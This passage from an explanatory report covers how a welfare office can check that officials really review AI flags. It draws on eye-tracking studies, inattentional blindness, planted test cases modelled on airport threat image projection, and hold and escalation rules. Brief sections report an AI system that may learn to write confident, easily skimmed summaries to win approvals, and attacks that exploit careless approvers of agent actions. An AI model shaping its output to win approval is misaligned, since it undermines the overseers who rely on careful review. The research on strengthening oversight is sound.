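Jei and colleagues tested an attention-aware display in a simulated military command centre. The participants, mostly students with military training, protected a convoy in hostile territory while three drones searched for missiles. Each person carried out one mission with the display and one without. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a cue only if the participant didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds. The cue was a message, a change of colour or a blinking red box.

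People scored higher with the cues on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late air strikes. But the improvement appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first, while those who started with the cues did about equally well both times.

The cues may still have helped. If everyone improved with practice, practice would have added to the benefit of the cues in one group and cancelled it in the other, which would produce this pattern if the two effects were about the same size. Jei and colleagues raise the possibility that the cues help only people who already know the task. They recommend a further experiment in which separate groups work with and without the cues.

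In interviews afterwards, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues find this encouraging because the cues didn't annoy anyone, and suggest that information can influence decisions without people being aware of it. Some participants may also have read the messages but taken them for an ordinary part of the display. For auditors, this result is a concern because people can fail to remember an alert that appeared on their screen, even one designed to catch their eye.

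The system directs attention but does not verify it. Once a commander's gaze reaches the right area, the software treats the change as seen. Participants also did not perform better when they looked longer. They spent a median of 19 seconds looking at the convoy's health bar without the cues and 13 seconds with them, probably because a convoy in trouble needs more watching.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, want software to learn when a highlight is worth the interruption. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the best score. The task is to supervise four delivery drones with eight readings each, such as battery level and whether the rotors work. At every step, the program loses points in two ways:

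- for each reading, the difference between its true value and what the supervisor believes it to be, multiplied by the importance of the reading
- 500 points for each highlight on the screen

A rotor reading is 1 when the rotor works and 0 when it doesn't, and has an importance of 100. If a rotor fails and the supervisor doesn't know, the program loses 100 points per step. It loses 500 points for highlighting the rotor for one step, so highlighting improves its score only if the supervisor would otherwise have remained unaware for more than five steps. This penalty discourages the program from highlighting everything.

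The training used a simulated supervisor instead of people. A model of human gaze predicted which icon the supervisor would look at next, and the simulation then corrected the supervisor's belief about that icon. The simulated supervisor therefore noticed and understood everything it looked at, which real people don't.

Klößner and colleagues describe an example in which a drone's rotor recovers during dangerous winds. The program highlights the rotor, the simulated supervisor looks at the wind reading and then at the rotor, and the program removes the highlight. A fixed rule that highlighted every critical event for five seconds would also have highlighted the wind, which the supervisor had already seen. In other cases, the program failed to highlight something it probably should have. These early results don't include a test on real supervisors, so they show that the method is feasible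 but not that it improves oversight.

Such systems could also adapt to the individual. With *Attune* (2026), a tool for people who supervise several robots, an operator watches a video of two robots while a tracker records the operator's gaze. Because the recording shows where the operator looked but not why, the operator then reviews some of the moments when their gaze shifted and says what caused each shift. A designer can use the answers to adapt the display to that operator.

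Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found in *From Gaze to Guidance* that an AI assistant that guesses the reason will sometimes get it wrong. They asked 36 people to read short passages about inflation and plate tectonics while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze. An AI model used the recording to work out where each reader had struggled, and a voice assistant then discussed the passage with them. For comparison, each person also used an assistant that had only the text and had to guess what a reader might find hard.

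Readers correctly recalled 96.3% of the facts tested after using the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% after using the other one. With three questions per passage, that is 104 correct answers out of 108, compared with 96. Scores on questions that tested deeper understanding did not clearly differ. Readers rated the gaze-based account of their difficulties as more accurate, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

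Several readers complained that the assistant had treated rereading as a sign of confusion. One said the parts they had reread were "the parts I understood the best". Another had skimmed a section because they already knew the subject, and the assistant treated this as a sign that they needed help. An auditor could make similar mistakes by taking rereading for diligence and skimming for neglect.

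### Systems that judge attention

*RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a check on the reviewer. The researchers recorded people's gaze while an AI suggested alarms in a drone-monitoring task, where people have to balance responding quickly against verifying the suggestion. People who relied on the AI appropriately, too much and too little showed different gaze patterns when verifying alarms. In a second user study, a model built from these patterns reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were still working. An interface could then remind someone to check while there was still time.

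This approach is more informative than a rule about the flag alone because it concerns whether the person examined the evidence. The welfare official would similarly look from the flag to the payslip, then to the form. But claim files vary more than the few readings that drone monitors look at all day, so the office would have to work out what proper checking looks like for each kind of flag.

Qu and colleagues tried to predict whether people would notice an emergency. Thirty people performed chest compressions on a mannequin while a headset displayed guidance on compression depth and speed. Partway through, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. The researchers then blanked the display, asked what had happened and what the person planned to do, and compared the answers with the person's behaviour. In 36 of 60 trials, they judged the person's awareness of the situation to be good.

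Before the emergency, people with good awareness spent less of their time looking at the headset's graphics and made longer, faster eye movements. A model trained on gaze from the preceding 21 seconds predicted awareness with 83% accuracy in people who were not in its training data, compared with 60% for always predicting "good".

The model is useful for spotting someone who is absorbed in one part of a task, but it would be a poor basis for judging individual flags. Suppose the welfare office had a model that was right 83% of the time, both for flags the official attended to and for flags they neglected. If the official attended to 180 of the day's 200 flags, the model would identify about 17 of the 20 neglected ones. It would also wrongly mark about 31 others as neglected, so nearly two-thirds of the flags it marked would be ones the official had attended to.

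Predictions from eye tracking may also become less accurate when the AI gives bad advice. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, had 54 people each judge whether 12 factual claims were true, four without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers then tried to predict people's mental effort, confidence and accuracy from their eye movements and pupil size. The relationship between these signals and people's state of mind changed with the advice, and a model trained on data from all three conditions did not work consistently across them.

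That is a serious difficulty for oversight. An office would train its model mostly on cases where the AI was right, since those are the most common, but would need it most when the AI was wrong. It couldn't use a separate model for wrong advice, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong.

### Looking without noticing

Even a perfect eye tracker couldn't show whether a person noticed what they looked at. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count how often a team passes a basketball, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene.

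In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

The four radiologists who reported the gorilla had almost certainly looked at it. If so, 16 of the 24 radiologists looked at it, and 25% of those 16 noticed it, compared with 17% of all 24. An auditor would therefore have learned little about whether a radiologist noticed the gorilla from knowing that they had looked at it, but much more from knowing that they had not, because none of the other eight reported it.

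Similar failures occur with things that matter to patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers, including the radiology experiments in the first four rows below. The last two rows come from *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with written reports.

| Who took part | What they were doing | What else was there | Share who reported it |
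|---|---|---|---|
| 24 radiologists | Searching scans for lung nodules | A picture of a gorilla | 17% |
| 699 anaesthetists and trainees | Assessing simulated surgical patients | A gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 5% |
| 50 radiologists | Searching scans for lung nodules | A large breast mass | 34% |
| The same 50 radiologists | Searching scans for lung nodules | Swollen lymph nodes | 70% |
| 46 doctors | Reading four radiology reports | A misplaced line about a normal eye examination | 22% |
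| 44 doctors | Reading four radiology reports | A quotation from *Doctor Who* | 75% |

The experiment by Kates and colleagues most closely resembles reading an AI flag. Ninety doctors, two-thirds of them still in training, had three minutes for each of four reports and had to describe any abnormalities. The researchers had inserted a sentence into the body of one report. Half of the doctors got a line from a television programme telling them not to blink, and the others got a statement that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light, which doesn't belong in a report on a body scan. In a pilot test, people who knew there was an inserted sentence found it easily.

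Doctors were far more likely to report the absurd sentence than the plausible one. If the same holds for AI flags, an official would probably notice a flag that contained gibberish but could easily miss one that was worded as usual but cited another claimant's payslip.

The 22% may understate how many doctors noticed the medical line because, as Kates and colleagues acknowledge, some may have noticed it without saying so. The instructions asked for abnormalities, and a doctor could have read about normal pupils, thought it slightly odd and moved on. The researchers did not track the doctors' eyes, so it is unclear how many of those who missed the line had looked at it.

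Hults and colleagues describe a study that tracked the gaze of 40 nursing students as they cared for a simulated patient who was going into shock from blood loss. Of the 40, 26 looked at the relevant signs for at least 200 milliseconds but did not respond to the problem. Some may have noticed the signs without knowing what they meant. The gaze recording alone could not distinguish this from a failure to notice them, and Hults and colleagues recommend asking people directly what they saw.

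Experience does not reliably stop people from missing unexpected events. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the original video. But Hults and colleagues compared results from a simulated operation and found that 83% of medical students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of qualified anaesthetists. The anaesthetists may have been better at ignoring what seemed irrelevant to their job.

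These rates probably don't apply directly to flags. Nobody had told the radiologists to look for gorillas, but an official who reads a flag knows that something may be wrong and often what it is. People notice much more when they know what to look for. The experiments apply better to whatever the flag doesn't mention. An official checking whether holiday pay explains a high payslip could look straight at the employer's name and not notice that it belongs to a different company.

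Treating such a miss as carelessness would also be unfair. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, attributes 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors to not perceiving an abnormality that was visible in hindsight. He quotes a Wisconsin appeals court's reasoning that a radiologist can follow all the proper procedures and still fail to perceive something. A gaze record could support an official who missed something in this way by showing that they had at least looked at the right documents.

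### Privacy and consent

Besides showing whether an official read a flag, a gaze recording can show when their eyes wandered, how slowly they read and, in some cases, signs of a medical condition that affects eye movements. The models also tend to need personal information. Sun and colleagues made better predictions about people outside the training data when they added details such as age, gender and willingness to trust technology. An employer that did the same would be using a worker's age and gender to judge whether they were paying attention, which could break discrimination law.

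Some people would fail an eye-tracking check however carefully they worked. A blind official who uses a screen reader never looks at a flag, and an official with involuntary eye movements may produce a recording that the software can't interpret. The office would need to give them another way to show that they had attended to a flag, without treating them as suspect.

Asking for consent does not solve the problem. The doctors in the experiment by Kates and colleagues did not know its real purpose at first, but the researchers explained it afterwards and let them withdraw their answers. An employee who refuses monitoring, however, may worry about their job. The EU's data protection authorities therefore consider that workers can rarely give their employer free consent, so the welfare office would normally need a different legal basis under the GDPR. It would also have to show that the monitoring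 was necessary and proportionate, and would probably have to formally assess the risks to its staff first.

It would be hard to show that eye tracking is necessary. The official handles only about 10 irreversible flags a day, and a restatement or a second official's opinion is less intrusive than a gaze recording and gives better evidence of understanding.

### Whether the EU's ban on inferring emotions applies

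Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban holds even if an employee consents. It has applied since 2 February 2025, unlike the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

Whether the ban covers eye tracking depends on what the software infers. The Act's introductory text lists emotions such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, and excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents, so cameras can check drivers for drowsiness without breaching the ban.

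Attention is not on either list. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that a school may use eye tracking in an online exam to see where students are looking, because this does not infer an emotion, but may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention. Whether a system is allowed therefore seems to depend on its method as well as its purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

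| What the software infers about the official | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Which part of the screen they looked at, and for how long | Probably not |
| Whether they are drowsy | Probably not, since fatigue is a physical state |
| Whether they are confused, confident or under mental strain | Unclear |
| Whether they are interested, judging by their facial expression | Probably |
| Whether they are anxious or frustrated | Yes, unless the medical or safety exception applies |

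The safety exception would be of little use to a welfare office because the Commission reads it as protecting life and health, not property, so preventing fraud or overpayment would not qualify. The third row is a problem for several systems. The assistant that Danry and colleagues built looks for confusion, and Sun and colleagues predict confidence and mental effort. An office that wants to stay clear of the ban should record only where the official looked and avoid software that scores their state of mind.

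Employers still have obligations when a system falls outside the ban. The AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. From December 2027, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

If the office does use eye tracking, it should process the images on the official's own computer, keep only an entry such as "payslip amount: looked at", and delete the rest immediately. If the entry shows that the official has not looked at the payslip, the computer could display a reminder before an irreversible decision. Eye tracking is best at detecting that someone has not looked, and a false alarm would delay the official by only a few seconds.

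A short trial with volunteers would avoid most of the legal difficulties and might be more useful. If eight of ten volunteers never look at the line showing which month a payslip covers, the office learns that the line is in the wrong place. It can then move the line for everyone and stop using the tracker.

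## Testing reviewers with planted cases

A gaze recording can show that the welfare official looked at a payslip, but not that they would have stopped the claim if the payslip had revealed a serious problem. The office can test this by putting a planted case, which is a claim with a known problem, into the queue and seeing what the official does. *Human review*, part of the guidance on auditing AI from the ICO, the UK regulator, lists a similar test as an optional way to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. It calls this "mystery shopping" and uses deliberately misleading information.

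A planted case goes through four steps:

1. Someone outside the review team writes the case and settles the correct answer in advance.
2. Software puts it among the real flags, where it looks like the rest.
3. The official decides, and the software records the decision but keeps it from taking effect.
4. The software tells the official that the case was a test and, if they missed the problem, what it was.

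The third step needs the most care. If the official stops a planted claim, no letter should go out and no fraud investigator should hear about it. If the AI learns from officials' decisions, it should not learn from this one. The official might try to phone the employer named on a fictional payslip, so the software should reveal the test as soon as they try to contact anyone. Anthropic avoided such problems in its experiment by changing only the text of the permission prompt.

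### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Passengers so rarely carry a bomb that ordinary work can't show whether a screener would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which shows screeners pre-recorded threats during their normal work. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*).

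There are two kinds of TIP. One projects a picture of a threat, such as a gun, into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The other shows a complete image, recorded earlier, of a different bag with a threat inside. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item. With the first kind of TIP, this is what happens next:

| What the screener does | Was there a projected threat? | What happens |
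|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | Yes | A message confirms the catch, and the screener examines the real bag again without the projected threat |
| Presses the button | No | A message says that there was no projected threat, and staff search the bag |
| Does not press the button | Yes | A message shows the screener what they missed |
| Does not press the button | No | The bag goes through |

EU law sets detailed rules for these systems, and several would suit a welfare office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires that the system give no hint that a test is coming. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to keep each person's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the tests are realistic and relevant. Where an airport uses complete images, its library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely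 to see the same one twice within 12 months.

Complete images work only if the screener can't see the actual bag, because seeing it would reveal the test. The welfare official works from files and never sees the claimant, so the office can use whole fictional claims. This is safer than altering a real claim, because an official who had judged the altered version would have to start again with the true one.

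Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues warn in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that screeners who only ever see projected threats may take the message that there was no projected threat to mean that the bag is safe. Similarly, an official who stops a suspicious claim and learns that it isn't a test might let it through. The office should therefore make a stop on a real claim take effect immediately and require a written reason to lift it.

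### Whether the tests look real

If a test looks artificial, a screener can catch it without being good at finding threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from the airport where they worked. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

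Most of the problems came from images of trays of loose items, such as shoes and laptops. The screeners found 65% of those images unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Images of cluttered bags looked more realistic than images of tidy ones, probably because clutter makes it hard to tell which object lies on top of another.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. Since unrealistic tests are generally easier, Riz à Porta and colleagues think TIP scores probably overstate the share of real threats that screeners would catch. They still consider TIP useful, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. They recommend projecting more threats into bags, but keeping some in the trays so that screeners don't stop paying attention to them.

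A planted claim can also look artificial. If the office raises the pay on a copied payslip but doesn't adjust the tax and the bank deposit to match, an observant official may notice the mismatch and recognise the test. Whoever writes the case should change every connected record. The office can then show colleagues sets of five claims, each containing one planted claim, and ask them to pick it out. If they are right much more often than the 20% expected by chance, the planted claims are too easy to recognise.

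### What the scores reveal about one screener

Airports use TIP scores to judge individual screeners. In the EU, screeners whose scores are too low need extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Buser and colleagues examined whether the scores are good enough for this, using 1.2 million TIP tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

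Buser and colleagues first looked at reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from luck, such as one screener getting easier images than another. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

Reaching 0.7 took 93 tests per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because scores had improved and were bunched near the top, leaving little difference between screeners to measure. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had grown familiar with the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

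They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher. TIP scores therefore predict how well someone finds real objects. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

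This evidence comes from one airport. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one dataset and no correlation in another.

### How many planted cases the office needs

Suppose the welfare office plants two serious cases a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days, and the official catches 30 of them (75%). The 95% Wilson interval, a margin of error that works well for proportions in small samples, runs from about 60% to 86%. The official probably misses more than one serious case in ten, but the office can't tell whether the true miss rate is closer to 15% or 40%.

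If the office requires a catch rate of 90%, it needs enough cases to distinguish an official who meets this standard from one whose true rate is 75%. A common approximation gives:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.75)]² ≈ 33

Using 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly failing an official who meets the standard at about 5%. Using 0.84 gives the office about an 80% chance of detecting an official whose true rate is 75%. At two cases per working day, 33 cases take just over three weeks.

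With the full month's 40 cases, the office could look into any official who misses eight or more. An official with a true catch rate of 90% would miss that many in about 4% of months, and one with a true rate of 75% in about 82%. Over a year of monthly tests, an official whose true rate stays at 90% has about a 40% chance of at least one such month, so a single bad month justifies a closer look but doesn't prove inattention.

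Ranking officials against each other takes longer than checking one against a fixed standard. The last column below assumes that officials differ from one another about as much as the airport's screeners did.

| Planted cases | Time needed | 95% interval if the official catches 75% | Reliability for comparing officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 weeks | 53% to 89% | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1 month | 60% to 86% | 0.43 |
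| 120 | 3 months | 67% to 82% | 0.69 |
| 240 | 6 months | 69% to 80% | 0.82 |

A ranking of officials after one month would therefore mostly reflect luck. The office can measure the review step as a whole much sooner. If ten officials of similar ability catch 300 of 400 planted cases in a month, the 95% confidence interval for their overall catch rate runs only from 71% to 79%.

### Why stopping everything must not count as attention

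An official who knows about the planted cases can catch all of them by stopping every claim. The office should therefore judge officials by their sensitivity, which also takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For an official who catches 75% of planted cases and wrongly stops 10% of harmless claims, this is 0.674 − (−1.282), or about 1.96.

| Official | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
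|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the claims | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |
| Stops anything that looks slightly odd | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |
| Stops almost everything | 95% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Stops 99 in 100, whatever they contain | 99% | 99% | 0 |

By catch rate alone, the official who reads the claims would come last. By sensitivity, that official comes first.

TIP often has this gap. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were correct because the bags broke the rules on liquids. The welfare office could plant harmless claims with known answers as well as serious ones. It could also use the share of all real flags that the official stops as a rough estimate of the rate for harmless ones, since 98% of real flags are harmless. If the official stops 10% of the harmless ones and 3 of the 4 serious ones, that share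 is about 11%, and using it instead of 10% lowers d′ only slightly, to about 1.9.

The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the evidence for a problem is equally variable in serious and harmless cases. Buser reports that in X-ray images it varies more in cases with a threat, and that a related measure, dₐ, fits better. The choice of measure can change how two officials compare. An official with rates of 75% and 10% has the same d′ as one with 90% and 25%, but the X-ray version of dₐ is about 1.75 for the first and 2.04 for the second. Nobody knows which measure suits benefit claims, so the office should report both rates alongside the sensitivity.

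### Choosing the cases

The planted cases should come at unpredictable times. If there are always two a day, an official who has found both by eleven o'clock can relax. The software could instead plant a random number each day, averaging two. It should also spread the cases over busy and quiet hours. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, screeners' catch rate fell during a long session only when they had many images to check per minute.

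The difficulty of planted cases matters as much as their frequency. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that some planted defects are far easier to catch than others, so a required catch rate of 90% means little unless the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same.

Cases that are too hard measure competence rather than attention. The office should first try each case on several officials who have plenty of time and know that something is wrong. If half of them can't find the problem, the office should use the case for training instead.

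The office should also vary the kind of error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested how an AI model checks financial briefs written by AI, used several kinds of wrong figure that would translate well to benefit claims:

| Wrong figure in a financial brief | Equivalent in a benefit claim |
|---|---|
| A figure from an earlier period | Last year's payslip |
| A total for the year so far instead of the quarter | Annual income in the box for monthly income |
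| Another company's figure | Another claimant's payslip |
| Two digits in the wrong order | €1,520 instead of €1,250 |

Planted cases should also include missing information. An office that plants only wrong figures won't learn whether its officials would notice a missing bank statement. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best one caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions rather than inserted mistakes. Human reviewers may have different blind spots.

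Officials should know that the office plants cases, but not which ones. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that TIP was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. A secret programme might measure ordinary work more accurately for a short time, but officials would discover it the first time the software revealed a test.

### Planting errors that the AI did not flag

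In the planted cases described so far, the flag marks the real problem. The office could also plant a claim in which the flag marks something harmless and the serious problem is elsewhere in the file. This tests whether the official examines the whole claim or only the flagged part.

An experiment with professional airport screeners suggests that people do worse on such cases. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each looked at 534 X-ray images of bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated detection aid drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames.

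The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong frames appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags, and another saw them only on bags that had a gun or knife somewhere outside the frame. For the third group, the wrong frames were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

Both groups that saw misleading frames missed more knives than the group whose wrong frames were all on harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent. Screeners in all three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs.

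If the misleading frames caused the whole 8-point difference in the catch rate, their effect on the images where they appeared must have been larger than 8 points. The catch rate covers all the knife images, and even in the group with the most misleading frames, only half of those images had one.

The screeners had practised with the aid, and the researchers had told them it might mark the wrong place. They recognised many of the wrong frames. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some people stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. The welfare official could likewise stop reading once holiday pay explains the high payslip.

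Nearly a quarter of the bags in this experiment contained a prohibited item, far more than at an airport. The researchers expect misleading frames to do more harm in real work, where threats are rare, but they did not test this.

The office should plant some cases of this kind but score them separately. A miss is evidence about whether the review step would catch the AI's mistakes, not evidence that the official ignored the flag, because they may have read and understood it and still missed the case. If the official's job is only to judge what the AI flagged, repeated misses are a reason to change the job description or give the official more time per claim.

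### What planted cases do to the work

Two planted cases a day raise the share of serious flags in the official's queue from 2% to about 3%. People miss fewer problems when problems are more common, which is one reason airports use TIP. But this also means that planting cases changes the miss rate the test is meant to measure. If the office plants cases for only one month a year, the official may be more careful in that month than in the other eleven. Planting them all year avoids this, because the official is then tested under ordinary working conditions.

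More frequent problems can also make people more willing to stop a claim without making them better at telling serious claims from harmless ones. If the official's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 8%, the official would wrongly stop payments to about six more claimants a day. The office should measure this rate before it starts planting cases and plant fewer if the rate climbs.

Even realistic cases become recognisable once officials discuss them. The office should give each case to different officials at about the same time and retire it after a limited number of uses. It should also compare the scores with independent evidence. If officials catch 95% of planted cases, but a colleague who re-examines closed claims keeps finding serious problems, the officials may have learned to spot the tests.

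The cases also take time away from real claimants. Two a day take eight minutes at four minutes each, or 40 minutes if they imitate irreversible decisions, which need 20 minutes each. Writing the cases may take even longer. An official who sees 40 a month needs 480 different cases a year, which take 240 hours to write at half an hour each. That is hard to justify for one official, but if 30 officials share a library, it comes to eight hours of writing per official. A small office could plant fewer cases, but it would then learn about the team rather than about individuals.

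Planted cases can also damage trust, especially if officials think the office is trying to catch them out. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that screeners would find TIP more motivating if fewer images looked unrealistic, because they would then take their scores more seriously. The welfare office can also let officials dispute a result, since the person who wrote the case may have overlooked an innocent explanation that made the official right to let the claim through. If eight out of ten officials miss the same planted case, the office should first check how the flag was worded and where the evidence was in the file.

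## What to do when a reviewer has not attended

When a check fails, the office may have a real claim that nobody has properly examined. It has to deal with that claim before working out why the official missed it, because money may go out or stop the same day. It can hold the action, put the question to the official again in a different form, and then pass the flag to a named colleague. If checks keep failing, the office should stop counting the review as a safeguard.

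### Holding the action

A hold means nothing takes effect until somebody examines the flag. Whether that is safe depends on what happens in the meantime. If the AI recommends stopping someone's housing support, a hold keeps the rent paid, but a hold on a new claim leaves the claimant without money. Because 98% of flags have a harmless explanation, an office that held every neglected new claim would delay about 49 valid claims for each one with a serious problem.

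A hospital trial ended early because blocking orders delayed treatment that patients needed. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that the trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians and compared two ways of preventing a dangerous combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and an antibiotic. For one group, the software blocked the order almost completely, and clinicians usually had to phone the pharmacy to override it. The other group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% in the other. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic.

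Alerts in general have a better record. Almost all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing. A wrong alert does less damage if it only interrupts the doctor than if it blocks the order.

The office should therefore choose, for each kind of flag, the default that does the least harm while the flag awaits review. It can keep paying an existing claimant, and pay a new one the part of the award that is consistent with both records. Every hold needs a time limit and someone with the authority to lift it the same day.

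### Asking again, then asking a colleague

If the official has just clicked past a flag, showing it again is likely to get another click. The second request should ask for something the official can't provide by clicking, such as the amount on the payslip. For high-stakes decisions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

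The second request should also show the official the underlying records instead of the AI's summary. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, asked 15 language models to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that separate software built from the action itself. They also refused 16% of the harmless actions shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study didn't test people, but a person also can't notice a problem that the description leaves out.

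Repeating a request once is enough, because each further repeat adds another chance of a careless approval. If an official carelessly approves 30% of requests, asking three times gives a 66% chance of at least one careless approval. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that limits how many requests can wait at once, merges duplicates, and makes each approval expire after a single use. In the welfare office, an approval given on Monday should likewise not cover a payment that someone changes on Wednesday.

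If the second request fails, the flag should go to one named colleague, because in Houston, follow-up was worse when an alert went to two doctors. The colleague needs a deadline before the next payment run and time to do the work. If one in ten of the 60 reversible and irreversible flags were passed on each day, that would typically mean five reversible flags and one irreversible one, which would take 40 minutes. If the colleague also misses the deadline, the flag should go to the manager who decides how many people work on the queue.

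### When the review no longer counts as a safeguard

Repeated failures to attend are evidence that the review step as a whole is not working. The office should then stop telling regulators and claimants that a person checks these decisions, and should not let the AI's recommendations take effect until it has another safeguard, such as a second official.

It also has to look back at decisions it has already made. A month of 20 working days produces 4,000 flags, too many to reopen. Mistakes do the most damage in the 200 irreversible ones, and reopening those at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible.

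Careless decisions can also affect the AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them. The system then learns to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval, which makes careful review even less likely. They argue that this could happen but have not measured it. The office can easily guard against it by leaving decisions from a failed period out of the training data.

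### Workload as the first suspect

Reading 200 flags at 63 seconds each takes three and a half hours, not counting the time to open any payslips. The sorted day described earlier took 7 hours and 15 minutes. Written reasons add 30 minutes, restatements about 10 minutes and two planted cases about 9 minutes, so the day now exceeds eight hours even without breaks. Even a conscientious official with that queue will skip something.

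The office can test this explanation by halving several officials' queues for a month and comparing their catch rates with everyone else's. If the rates improve, the problem was mostly workload. If they don't, the office should look at the wording of the flags, then training and incentives, before it blames an individual.

There are several ways to lighten the load, and each has a cost.

| Change | Effect on the official's day | What the office may lose |
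|---|---|---|
| Group flags about the same claim | If the 50 reversible flags concern 40 claims, about 30 minutes saved | An official who explains one flag may assume the explanation covers the other |
| Rank flags by what a mistake would cost | No time saved, but the cheapest mistakes fall at the end of the day | A serious flag with a low rank gets the least attention |
| Suppress the 100 flags least likely to be serious | 1 hour and 45 minutes less reading | Nobody sees the serious claims among them |

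Grouping works best when the flags share a file, as they do here. Letting one answer cover future cases is riskier. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, giving a careless approver an "allow similar" option raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

Suppression can increase the number of serious claims the official stops, but only if it improves review of the remaining flags enough to make up for the serious claims it removes. Suppose the 100 suppressed flags contain one serious claim every two days, so the official sees an average of 3.5 serious claims a day instead of 4. An official who used to catch 60% of them must now catch about 69% to stop as many as before. In general, if suppression removes a share s of the serious claims, the official stops more than before only if the catch rate on the rest rises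 by a factor of more than 1/(1 − s).

The office can't calculate s unless it keeps the suppressed flags and has someone examine a sample. If it deletes them, the official's catch rate will look better even if more serious claims get through overall.

A safer way to reduce the number of flags is to remove their causes. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did something similar when they steered a coding agent away from known pitfalls before it started. If holiday pay explains dozens of flags every April, officials could ask the AI team to make the system check the holiday-pay line before raising a flag.

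### Asking for approval only where it matters

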